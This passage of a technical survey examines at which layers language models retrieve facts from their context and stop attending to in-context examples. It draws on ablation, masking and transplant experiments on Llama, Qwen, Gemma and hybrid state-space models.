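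The experiments on the full 32-layer model avoid this problem. Bick and colleagues gave it a dictionary of words and numbers and asked for the number paired with one word. With 20 pairs, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without L16H22 and to 62% without L17H24. The loss from removing L17H24 grew as the dictionary got larger. The two heads therefore help with retrieval beyond multiple-choice questions, but the full model doesn't depend entirely on either one.

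How much the lookup depended on single heads varied with whether the prompt ended in a space. Bick and colleagues could identify important heads with dictionaries of 20–30 pairs when there was no space at the end, but needed much longer dictionaries to see similar effects when they added one. They suspect that the space spreads the work over more heads.

When they disabled more of the heads that mattered for the dictionary task, other abilities suffered too:

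| Heads disabled in Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | GSM8K (math) | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1 | 27.3 | 68.5 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 21.7 | 67.1 |
| 20 | 38.1 | 9.4 | 64.8 |
| 30 | 38.7 | 7.8 | 64.4 |

The format of a test can matter as much as its content. Bick and colleagues disabled 20 attention heads and tested the model on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Accuracy fell from 54.9% to 47.3% when they scored the probability of each answer text, but from 84.3% to 49.3% when the model had to reply in a chat.

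Hybrid models combine state-space layers with a few attention layers, and the attention layers perform the aggregate step. In Zamba2-7B, Bick and colleagues stopped nine attention heads from contributing at the final position and left every state-space layer intact. MMLU accuracy dropped from 64.3% to 34.9%, while knowledge scores stayed at about 70%.

They also trained state-space layers, one by one, to imitate the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and built a model from them. This model scored 64% on knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%. Putting back Llama's original layer 17 raised the MMLU score to 50%, and putting back only the head L17H24 raised it to 44%. Most other layers made little difference or lowered the score. This improvement is stronger evidence than damage from an ablation, because a layer whose removal merely disrupts the model would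 not restore the ability when added.

### Where the final position reads a name

Removing layers from the top cannot reveal retrieval that happens in those layers. He et al. instead tested windows of layers at all depths of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Their prompts are about 20 words long. In one, a visitor signs a register with a name, and the model has to repeat it. Most of the prompts contain nothing that could be mistaken for the answer, so the task involves copying but hardly any searching.

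Their first method, genie-in-a-bottle, combines the transplants and masking described above so that the final position can attend to the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 neighboring layers. An answer counts as a success if it identifies the right person, even with a different part of the name. No window in the first half of the stack produced a success. In the second half, success with eight-layer windows peaked around layer 20, collapsed around layer 24 and recovered somewhat towards the top. With 12-layer windows, it came close to full recovery near the top. These positions are approximate because each layer number stands for a window that covers at least 22% of the stack.

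The second method, attention lobotomy, zeroes attention weights after the softmax. Blocking attention to the name in eight layers at a time caused few or no failures when those layers were in the first half of the model. Failures were most common when the blocked layers were just above the middle or at the top. Blocking around layer 24 had almost no effect on four of the five types of prompt.

He and colleagues describe the two groups as both necessary and sufficient. Strictly, this cannot be true of each group separately, because if the upper group were sufficient by itself, the model could do without the lower one. The results fit a weaker claim, that each group can deliver the name some of the time and the model does best with both. The sufficiency test was also more selective, using only single-token names and excluding prompts on which the model gave a wrong name or garbled text when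 the surrounding words could no longer attend to the name.

The surrounding words contribute even though they do not usually store the name. When only the final position lost access to the name, nearly all answers were wrong, so the model could not recover it from the rest of the prompt. For the two types of prompt that suffered most when the surrounding words lost access, He and colleagues restored those words' access in just two layers at a time. Restoring it in layers 5–6, 12–13 or 19–20 helped considerably, and layers 5–6 were the most effective overall. Attention between other tokens in early layers can thus prepare a lookup that the final position performs much later.

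A description that follows a name can sometimes store the name. When He and colleagues added "a physicist" after "Einstein" and again blocked the final position from attending to the name itself, the model answered correctly more often, although most answers were still wrong. Adding an incorrect profession or "a human" did not produce this improvement.

### How the model finds the right place

If a prompt mentions many people and things, the model has to select the right one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied this with lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about one person. They distinguish three kinds of pointer that the final position can use to find the answer. A positional pointer points to a place in the list, such as the second clause. A lexical pointer points to the clause that contains the word in the question. A reflexive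 pointer points directly to the answer token.

To tell the pointers apart, they asked what Tim loves and replaced the final position's vector with one from another prompt. In that prompt, the second clause said that Ann loves pie, and the question was about Ann. If the transplanted vector carries a positional pointer, the model should answer "jam", the item in the second clause of the original list. A lexical pointer should produce "ale", which Ann loves in the original, and a reflexive pointer should produce "pie". If the vector has no influence, the model should still answer "tea".

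In lists of 20 clauses, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on the positional pointer for the first and last clauses. In the middle, the positional pointer accounted for only about 20% of the answers. It had become imprecise there and often led to a neighboring clause, while the other two pointers remained exact. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a formula for the score of clause $i$:

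$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses the pointers refer to. The first term is a bell curve around $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list, and each other term applies to only one clause. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's actual probabilities. An exact positional pointer alone scored 0.44, lower than the 0.5 from treating all clauses as equally likely.

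Attention knockout showed the order of the steps in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. When the answer comes before the queried word in its clause, as "Ann" comes before "ale" in "Ann loves ale", the queried word in the question must first collect a reflexive pointer. Blocking this step in layers 8–12 reduced accuracy to 6%. The final position then attends to the queried word in the question. Blocking that attention in layers 11–16 reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%, and also blocking attention to the token after the word reduced it to below 10%. The final position holds the pointers in layers 16–18 and fetches the answer in the layers just above.

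Gur-Arieh and colleagues confirmed that the pointer and the answer are distinct with a further transplant, using a vector from a prompt whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the original list. When they transplanted the vector at the last layer before the fetch, the model did not answer "cod", because the pointer had nothing to refer to. One layer higher, it did, because the vector now contained the answer itself. The layer where the fetch begins differed among the nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested, but was the same for every task within each model.

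### Whether the same heads retrieve every time

Wu and colleagues found that only some retrieval heads are always active. Long-text versions of Llama 2 7B and Yi 6B had 12 and 36 such heads, respectively. The other retrieval heads were active only for certain tokens or contexts. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) later tracked retrieval heads token by token in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, as models repeated a random string from a long text. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads copied at any one step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once. In Qwen3-8B, 415 of 1,152 heads copied at least once.

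Lin and colleagues compared the heads active at each step with a fixed list of the 20 highest-scoring heads. They measured overlap as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. It was only 0.18–0.46 in five models. Extending the list to 100 heads reduced the overlap further, to 0.12 in Llama 3.1 8B. They infer that the active heads do not simply rotate within a somewhat larger fixed group.

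Their numbers suggest the opposite. If all 13 active heads were among the top 100, the overlap would be 13/100, or 0.13, so a value of 0.12 means that nearly all of them were. The same calculation gives a similar result for the other four models. The active heads change from token to token, but mostly within a set of about 100.

Masking the heads active at each step still did far more harm than masking the same number from the fixed list. On 5,000-token texts, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.0 as the number of masked heads rose to 20. Between four and seven heads from the fixed list then became active in their place, but they did not restore the correct answer. Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, where they scored heads by their attention to the relevant facts. An experiment that masks a fixed list can therefore underestimate how much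 a model depends on retrieval heads.

Averages over many tokens are more stable. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) reports that heads in two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B kept nearly the same scores across documents, and that almost all strong retrieval heads were in the second half of the layers.

Which heads qualify as retrieval heads depends on the length of the text. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), a study of vision-language models, only 71% of the text retrieval heads found at 128K tokens were also found at 8K. Heads that qualified only at 128K were on average 19 layers higher than those that qualified only at 8K. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that the mechanism changed with length. As they added up to 10,000 tokens of filler between clauses, the lexical pointer lost influence, and the positional pointer became unreliable for most of the first half of the list.

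The answer also depends on the task and the scoring method. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that counting exact copies can miss heads that retrieve by meaning. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) finds such heads mainly in the late layers of several models. Even for literal copying, Bayram found that two scoring methods agreed on only 22% of the retrieval heads in Qwen2.5 7B and 47% in OLMo-2 7B.

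The heads that best rank documents by relevance are another distinct group. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) found that the best eight ranking heads in Llama 3.1 8B included none of the best eight from the needle test and tended to lie in lower layers. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) identified "contextual heads", which control a model's overall attention to relevant passages. In Llama 3.2 3B, only five of the top 20 contextual heads were also among the top 20 retrieval heads. The contextual heads lay mainly in middle and late layers, while retrieval heads occurred throughout the model.

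### The positions compared

Dividing a layer's number by the model's total gives the share of the stack below it, which makes models of different depth comparable.

| Model | Step | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Surrounding words attend to the name | 5–6 of 36 (most effective group) | 0.14–0.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Word in the question collects a reflexive pointer | 8–12 of 26 | 0.31–0.46 |
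| Gemma 2 2B | Final position attends to the word in the question | 11–16 of 26 | 0.42–0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gather head, then aggregate head | 16 and 17 of 32 | 0.50 and 0.53 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | Equivalent of gather and aggregate heads | 35 and 36 of 64 | 0.55 and 0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B | Final position reads the name (first group) | around 20 of 36 | about 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Final position holds the pointers before the fetch | 16–18 of 26 | 0.62–0.69 |
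| Qwen3-8B | Weak region | around 24 of 36 | about 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | Final position reads the name (second group) | near the top | close to 1 |

Llama 3.1 8B, Falcon-Mamba and the first group of layers in Qwen3-8B look up the fact at similar depths, although the models have different architectures and the experiments used different methods. Gemma 2 2B looks it up in somewhat later layers, at about the depth of Qwen3-8B's weak region. This difference may be due to the tasks, since Gemma had to choose among up to 20 clauses and Qwen only had to repeat a name.

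The second group in Qwen3-8B has no counterpart in the shortened Llama model, which could still pick the right letter without its upper 14 layers. The full Llama model may still retrieve facts in those layers. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), language-specific retrieval heads were most common in the final layers of the same Llama 3.1 8B. Producing a single letter may depend less on the upper layers than reproducing a name or a sentence does.

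Most of these positions come from short prompts. Wu and colleagues used prompts of up to 50,000 tokens, but they were looking for heads and drew no conclusions about depth. The heads that qualify only in very long texts tend to lie in higher layers, so a model may read a fact from a long document in later layers than the table suggests.

The table also helps to explain how Song and colleagues could find shallow layers critical for retrieval even though the final position reads the answer in much higher layers. With some prompts, this late step in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B depends on information that other tokens have already exchanged, which can happen in the lower half of the stack. An ablation there can therefore disrupt retrieval before the final position attends to the fact.

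## Why does removing the first layers destroy retrieval?

Song and colleagues removed the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B one at a time and tested key-value retrieval after each removal. Accuracy fell by up to 0.8 when they removed one of the first few layers. It stayed nearly perfect when they removed any other layer, even though the final position usually reads the answer in a layer above the middle of the stack. They concluded that early representations encode the ability to retrieve, and that middle and deep layers contribute less to it.

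That conclusion does not follow, because later layers may depend on a layer's output regardless of the task, and other layers may take over the lookup if the layer that performs it is removed.

### What else fails without the first layers

Song and colleagues also ran the experiment on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description and has no stored value to look up. Removing early layers lowered accuracy by up to 0.3, or by up to 0.5 with a different scoring method, while removing later layers made almost no difference. Retrieval and HellaSwag therefore both depend on the early layers, which suggests that these layers do something more general than retrieval.

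Earlier work had found the same pattern on ordinary text. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models. Without the first layer, the models spread their predictions over many tokens and were mostly wrong. Deleting a middle layer or swapping it with a neighbor did little damage. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any layer but the first barely raised perplexity. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding. Without it, the later layers receive vectors unlike those they processed during training. Such a model would probably fail any test, so its failure at retrieval is weak evidence about where retrieval happens.

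The lack of damage from removing higher layers is also weak evidence. Bick and colleagues impaired key-value retrieval in the same Llama model by removing one head in layer 17, but Song and colleagues saw no clear loss from removing the whole layer. The size of the dictionary may explain the difference, because removing that head did more damage as the dictionary grew. With a short dictionary, the remaining layers may still be able to retrieve the value.

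Song and colleagues suspected that Llama 3.1 8B was too strong to reveal a dependence on middle layers, so they tested the older LLaMA-1 7B, which also has 32 layers. Removing either of its first two layers lowered accuracy by up to 0.6, and removing layer 8 or layer 10 also lowered it noticeably. They then removed the heads in layers 8 and 10 one at a time. The most damaging removal in layer 8 lowered accuracy by about 0.05, and the effects in layer 10 were smaller. They infer that a few specialized heads dominate retrieval. Such small losses are consistent with that, but also with many heads contributing to retrieval and partly compensating for one another. Layers 8 and 10 lie at 0.25 and 0.31 of the depth, where tokens in other models exchange information that the final position uses later, so these heads may prepare the lookup without performing it.

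### Replacing the first layers in a hybrid model

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) tried to tell these roles apart by replacing a model's first layers with something too simple to search. They studied hybrid models, in which most layers use linear attention. A linear-attention layer compresses the text so far into a fixed-size state, which it updates with each new token, instead of keeping the keys and values of all earlier tokens. This saves memory, but the layer cannot look up an exact earlier token as ordinary (softmax) attention can.

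The term also covers state-space layers such as Mamba. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) illustrates how the compression weakens recall. When 500 unrelated tokens separated a fact from the question, models with only linear attention recalled the fact 72–98% of the time, compared with at least 99.5% for transformers. With 2,000 tokens in between, the linear models recalled it at most 73% of the time.

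The main model in the study by Zeng and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B, has 32 layers. Each softmax layer follows three linear-attention layers, so the softmax layers, counting from 0, are 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31. Each prompt listed eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel", and the model had to give the value of one key. The start of the reply was already filled in, so the model only had to produce the value as its next token.

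Zeng and colleagues first removed layers from the top, as Bick and colleagues had done, and scored the shortened models on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is the full model's performance. Retrieval scored 0 in every model that ended below layer 19 and 0.67 once layer 19 was included. With 24 layers, retrieval reached 0.94, while knowledge tests were still at 0.47. Zeng and colleagues call layer 19 the reader. It lies at 0.59 of the model's depth, in the same region as the lookup in ordinary transformers.

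They then restored all the layers and zeroed the output of linear attention in layers 0–2 at every position, leaving the MLP blocks and all softmax layers intact. Accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.01, and the reader's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. Zeroing it in layer 0 alone cut accuracy to 0.05, while zeroing any other single linear-attention layer had little effect. The model thus shows the pattern that Song and colleagues saw in Llama, although its retrieval begins at layer 19.

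Next, Zeng and colleagues replaced layers 0–2 with a linear map that processes each token separately:

$$\hat{y}_i = W x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector that enters these layers at position $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ replaces the vector that would normally leave them, and $W$ is the same matrix at every position. Ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large weights, fits $W$ to the layers' original inputs and outputs. Since $\hat{y}_i$ depends only on $x_i$, the map cannot compare a question with a dictionary or move information from one token to another.

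| Layers 0–2 of Qwen3.5-9B | Retrieval accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.00 | 10.6 |
| Replaced by the linear map | 1.00 | 44.7 |
| Linear attention zeroed, MLP blocks kept | 0.01 or less | 1,059 |
| Removed entirely | 0.00 | about 60,000 |

Retrieval was perfect with the map in place, so these layers do not perform the search. Zeng and colleagues call them the Encode block and conclude that they preserve the identity of each token. The embeddings stay in the residual stream even when these layers add nothing, however, so the layers seem instead to convert them into a form that the layers above can use. Removing them also damages more than retrieval, since a model with a perplexity above 1,000 can hardly predict ordinary text. The original layers do more than the map, because perplexity with the map was still four times its normal value, but this task did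 not need whatever else they do.

A transplant experiment supports the same explanation. Zeng and colleagues changed the entry "apple=red" to "apple=yellow", then gave the token "yellow" the output that layers 0–2 had produced for "red". When asked about the apple, the model answered "red" in 98% of cases. Swapping two keys in this way worked equally often, but using the output of any other group of linear-attention layers never worked. Restoring the original input embeddings instead worked every time. This is expected because it recreates the original prompt, though Zeng and colleagues find it surprising.

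All the keys and values in these prompts were single tokens. Many names and rarer words consist of several tokens, which a model has to combine. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examined twelve transformers and found that this happens mainly in the first 6–30% of layers, where attention carries a signal from one piece of a word to the next. A map that treats every token separately cannot combine the pieces, so it might fail on a dictionary of multi-token words unless higher layers could take over.

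### The layers just below the reader

Zeng and colleagues got almost the opposite result when they zeroed the linear attention in layers 16–18, directly below the reader. Accuracy stayed at 1.00, although the reader's attention to the right entry again fell from 0.83 to 0.06 and the right value's logit lead over an alternative shrank from 23.8 to 11.6. The model still answered correctly because the softmax layers 23 and 27 recovered the value.

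To find out what layers 16–18 contribute, Zeng and colleagues ran two prompts with the same dictionary, one asking about "banana" and the other about "ginger". They copied the output of linear attention in these layers at the final position of the first prompt into the second. The model then gave banana's value instead of ginger's in 99 of 100 such pairs, and the reader's attention moved to the banana entry. The answer never changed when they copied outputs from any other group of linear-attention layers, from only one of the three layers, or from the dictionary's tokens instead of the final position.

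Layers 16–18 could have been affecting either the reader's query at the final position or the keys of the dictionary tokens. Zeng and colleagues computed queries and keys with and without these layers, combined them, and measured how selective the reader's attention was:

$$s = \log a_t - \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \neq t} \log a_j$$

Here $a_t$ is the attention on the requested entry and the $a_j$ are the attention on the seven others. In the intact model $s$ was 5.45, which means that the requested entry received about 230 times the geometric mean of the attention on the others. When the query was computed without layers 16–18, $s$ fell to 1.36, a ratio of about four, and the requested entry ranked first in only about half of the prompts. When the keys were computed without those layers, $s$ was still 4.80 and the requested entry always ranked first. Layers 16–18, which Zeng and colleagues call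 the Address block, therefore mainly shape the query.

The fixed-size state of these layers contains the information about which key to look for before the model reaches the final token. Copying that state from the banana prompt just before the final token redirected 99% of the answers, but copying only the vector that enters layer 16 at the final token redirected none.

A map that treats each token separately cannot replace these layers. Zeng and colleagues tested this in Granite 4.0 1B, an IBM hybrid model with 40 layers, four of which use softmax attention. The model scored 0.01 without its address layers and 0.24 with a linear map in their place. It scored 0.92 with the address layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a 24-layer model, joined to Granite by fitted linear maps, even though the two models use different kinds of linear attention.

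The layers a model can't retrieve without can be entirely different from the layers that perform the lookup, which means selecting the entry through attention and bringing its value to the final position. Qwen3.5-9B fails without layers 0–2, although they do no searching. Layer 19 performs the lookup, and layers 16–18 determine which entry it selects, yet the model still answers correctly when layer 19 hardly attends to that entry. Removing parts one at a time and recording only accuracy would therefore identify layers 0–2 but miss layers 16–19.

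The distinction also helps explain an apparent contradiction between two studies of hybrid models. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) ablated the softmax attention of RecurrentGemma and Jamba models. Retrieval accuracy fell to 0%, and they concluded that retrieval depends "exclusively" on these layers. Their result shows that linear layers cannot retrieve without softmax attention, but in the models that Zeng and colleagues studied, softmax attention also needs the linear layers to retrieve.

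### Smaller and larger hybrids

The first linear-attention layers were essential in all four models that Zeng and colleagues examined most closely, two from the Qwen3.5 family and two from Granite. Models differ far more in how much they depend on their address layers. The following figures are averages over three ways of writing the dictionary, which is why Qwen3.5-9B scores 0.92 here and not 1.00.

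| Model | Layers | Groups of address layers | First reader (share of depth) | Accuracy without address layers | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 24 | 1 | 15 (0.63) | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 1 | 15 (0.63) | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 1 | 19 (0.59) | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 1 | 19 (0.59) | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 5 | 39 (0.61) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
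| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 3 | 27 (0.68) | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Removing the address layers ruins retrieval in the smallest Qwen model and almost eliminates it in Granite 4.0 1B. In the 4B and 9B models, linear-attention layers above the address layers carry a weaker signal about the requested key. The stronger signal from the address layers normally overrides it, but when those layers are removed, the weaker signal is enough for later layers to retrieve the value.

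In models up to 9B, a single group of address layers guides three readers, because the first reader influences the ones above it. In the two largest models, the query no longer passes from one reader to the next. Several groups of address layers form a chain, each guiding readers above it, and no single group can redirect the answer. Transplanting only one group at a time would therefore have revealed no address layers in the 27B model. When Zeng and colleagues transplanted the groups together, the model followed the other prompt's question in 98% of cases.

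Size alone does not explain how well a model retrieves without its first layers. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has the most parameters, but its score still fell to 0.34, close to that of the 2B model. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the number of active parameters may matter more than the total. The family has only one model of this kind, which is not enough to tell.

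### Do ordinary transformers work the same way?

The models that Song and colleagues tested have softmax attention in every layer. Their first layers may also serve mainly to put tokens into a usable form, but this is an inference. A direct test would be to replace the first layers of Llama 3.1 8B with a linear map for each token and rerun key-value retrieval. No published study appears to have done this.

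The part of the account about the query has better support. Gur-Arieh and colleagues redirected retrieval in ordinary transformers, including Llama 3.1 8B, by transplanting the final position's vector. They also showed that the word in the question can specify the target without information from the list. When they blocked that word from attending to any of the listed items in all layers of Gemma 2 2B, accuracy was still 90%, provided the answer came after the queried word in its clause. However, they transplanted the whole residual stream, which contains the output of every lower layer, so the transplants do not show which layers built the query.

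Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, offer indirect evidence about the remaining attention. They converted a transformer with about a billion parameters into a hybrid that kept only ten of its attention heads (2%), and trained recurrent heads to imitate the others. The hybrid recovered over 95% of the original's performance on tasks that rely on retrieval. Recurrent heads can therefore replace most of the transformer's softmax attention, but they still pass information between tokens, so this is a much weaker test than replacing attention with a map that cannot.

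Studies that did fit linear maps to transformers give reason for caution. In *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), a linear map explained about 95% of the variance in the output of GPT-2's first layer, but only 17% in Mistral 7B. Even a close fit can hurt a model's predictions. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) replaced only the MLP block in layer 0 of a Llama model with a linear map that explained 96% of the variance, and perplexity rose by 76 points. Neither study measured retrieval, which survived in Qwen3.5-9B despite a large rise in perplexity, so retrieval could still either survive or fail in the experiment on Llama.

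The damage in Llama may also come from losing the attention sink. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B forms its sink within the first two layers, the region where Song and colleagues saw retrieval collapse. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output doesn't blend different tokens and is larger than the output at other positions. The MLP blocks amplify this difference until the first token has a very long vector with a fixed direction, and heads throughout the model then attend to that token.

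A very small ablation can stop heads from using the first token as a sink. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) deleted what the MLP block in layer 0 of LLaMA3 8B adds at the first token only. Normally 85–100% of the heads in a layer use that token as a sink, but none did after the deletion. Removing all of layer 0 deletes this contribution too, along with everything the layer does for the dictionary's tokens.

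Skipping layer 0 at every position except the first could separate the two explanations. The first token's vector would stay the same as in the intact model, because it depends on no other token. If retrieval still collapsed, the loss of the sink's vector could not be the cause.

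## At what depth can a model stop attending to its in-context examples?

When a Llama model translates between English and French, it can stop attending to the example translations about halfway through its layers. Some models need the examples for longer, up to 78% of the depth in GPT-Neo. All of these models learned to translate during training, so the examples only have to show which task to perform. If a prompt instead uses invented labels, the model has to learn their meaning from the examples, and in Qwen3-4B the final position reads the examples mainly at 58–81% of the depth.

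### Hiding the examples from a given layer upward

Sia and colleagues first tested this with GPT-Neo 2.7B, BLOOM 3B and two versions of LLaMA 7B. Each prompt contained five example translations and a new sentence to translate, marked only with "Q:" and "A:" so that the format did not reveal the task. For each layer in turn, they hid the examples from that layer and every layer above it, then scored the output in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a reference.

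The results fell into three phases. When the mask began in the lowest layers, BLEU stayed close to zero. As the starting layer moved up through a few middle layers, BLEU rose in jumps of more than 20 points. It then leveled off near the intact model's score. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe a similar division for prompts in general, in which the model first gathers information and then processes it.

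A later version of the study, *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, adds Llama 3.1 8B and StarCoder2, a family of models that generate code.

| Model | Task | Performance levels off when the mask starts at | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Translation | around layer 25 of 32 | 0.78 |
| BLOOM 3B | Translation | layers 15–20 of 30 | 0.50–0.67 |
| LLaMA 7B | French to English | around layer 14 of 32 | 0.44 |
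| LLaMA 7B | English to French | around layer 18 of 32 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | French to English | around layer 13 of 32 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English to French | around layer 16 of 32 | 0.50 |
| StarCoder2 3B | Writing programs | around layer 19 of 30 | 0.63 |

Elsewhere Sia and colleagues give layers 13–15 as the overall figure for LLaMA, which fits translation into English better than translation into French. English dominates the training data of most of these models, and they could stop attending to the examples at an earlier layer when translating into English. Llama 2 7B, which is poor at programming, improved only gradually on code as the mask was moved to later layers. The sharp rise may therefore depend on how well a model already performs the task.

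When Sia and colleagues hid the whole prompt as a control, GPT-Neo and LLaMA never returned to normal quality, no matter which layer the mask started at. In the later version, they also tested Llama 3.1 8B with only the new sentence hidden. Translation quality began to rise at a higher layer than when they hid the examples, rose more slowly, and often leveled off only a few layers below the top.

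In Sia and colleagues' single-layer test, removing attention from any one of layers 15–18 worsened LLaMA's translations into French, and removing it from any one of layers 10–15 worsened GPT-Neo's. They note that these are roughly the layers in which the masking curves rise most steeply. However, removing a layer's attention also stops it from attending to the new sentence, so the damage does not show that the layer was attending to the examples. The test can also miss layers that do attend to them. GPT-Neo tolerated the loss of attention in any one layer from 15 upward, yet it needed access to the examples up to about layer 25. Apparently, several layers in that range can attend to the examples, and each can make up for the loss of another.

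A training experiment points to the same region. In the later version, Sia and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights in a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using up to 800 sentence pairs, and then asked for translations without examples or instructions. Normally the model would continue in the source language. The extra weights helped most in layers just below the point where the masking curve levels off. With only 400 pairs, they worked for translation into English mainly in layers 10–15 and failed for translation into French in every layer. Weights near the top have fewer layers left to influence, which may account for part of this pattern.

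If no token attends to the examples from layer $r$ upward, the model does not have to compute the examples' vectors in those layers. With $n$ layers and $k$ examples, the fraction of processing saved is roughly

$$\frac{n-r}{n} \times \frac{k}{k+1}$$

The second factor is the examples' share of the text, assuming the new sentence and its translation are together as long as one example. For LLaMA 7B with five examples and $r = 14$, the formula gives a saving of 47%, and Sia and colleagues report about 45%. With $r = 18$, where translation into French levels off, the formula gives only 36%.

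### Label words as collecting points

Masking shows at which layer the model can stop attending to the examples, but not how their content reaches the final position. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes that in classification tasks, where each example ends with a label such as "positive", the content of each example moves to its label word in shallow layers and from there to the final position in deep layers. "Deep" here covers the upper half of the layers, which is 24–47 of the 48 in GPT-2 XL.

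Wang and colleagues arrived at this account by estimating how much each attention weight matters to the loss $\mathcal{L}$, a measure of the model's error:

$$I_l = \left| \sum_h A_{h,l} \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}} \right|$$

$A_{h,l}$ is the matrix of attention weights for head $h$ in layer $l$, and $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. An entry of $I_l$ is large if the corresponding attention weight is large and the loss is sensitive to it. In shallow layers, the weights from label words to the preceding text were among the most important. In deep layers, the weights from the final position to the label words were the most important.

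They then tested the shallow part by stopping the label words from attending to any earlier token in either the first five or the last five layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Blocking the first five often changed the model's answer, but blocking the last five made almost no difference. Doing the same to random non-label words also had little effect, so the damage did not come merely from isolating some tokens in the early layers. But this comparison left out the middle layers, where label words might still be gathering information.

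The evidence for the deep part is weaker because it is a correlation. In deep layers, the label that received more attention from the final position tended to be the one the model chose, with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A practical test adds some support, because when Wang and colleagues replaced the examples with precomputed states of their label words, the model lost little accuracy and ran 1.8 times as fast.

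Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, confirmed the route in newer models but found that the gathering happens in higher layers. Their prompts labeled sentences with invented words, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. They ran pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as which label went with which class, and transplanted vectors from one prompt to the other.

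In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, about 20 heads in layers 10–23 write the class of each example sentence into the vector of the label that follows it. About 90 heads, mainly in layers 21–29, then attend from the final position to the labels whose class matches that of the new sentence. Heads in layers 30–35 turn the information they collect into a prediction. When Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, transplanting only the label tokens' values in layers 21–29 reproduced 86% of the effect on the answer.

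Llama 3.2 3B, with 28 layers, also uses its middle layers for this. Gao and Gao changed one example's sentence to the other class and transplanted the keys and values of the label tokens, a quarter of the layers at a time. The transplants had a clear effect in layers 7–20 and almost none in layers 0–6 or 21–27. Blocking the first five layers may have done so much damage in Wang and colleagues' experiment because label words need some context from those layers before they can gather their examples' content later. The models also differ in age and size, so the two results need not conflict.

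### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Researchers have proposed two kinds of attention head as the source of in-context learning. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If the text contains [A][B] and [A] appears again, the head attends to [B] and makes the model more likely to predict [B] next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, beyond literal copying. A function-vector head produces a compact description of the task, such as "give the capital of this country". Adding its output to a prompt without useful examples can make the model perform the task.

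Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they fed each model 50 random tokens $r_1, \dots, r_{50}$ followed by the same tokens again, $r'_1, \dots, r'_{50}$, and measured how much attention a head gives to the token that came next the first time:

$$S_{\text{ind}}(h) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

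To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers among the examples in a prompt, giving a prompt $\tilde{p}$ that no longer demonstrates the task. They then replaced the head's output with $\bar{a}_h$, its average output on intact prompts for that task, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer $y$:

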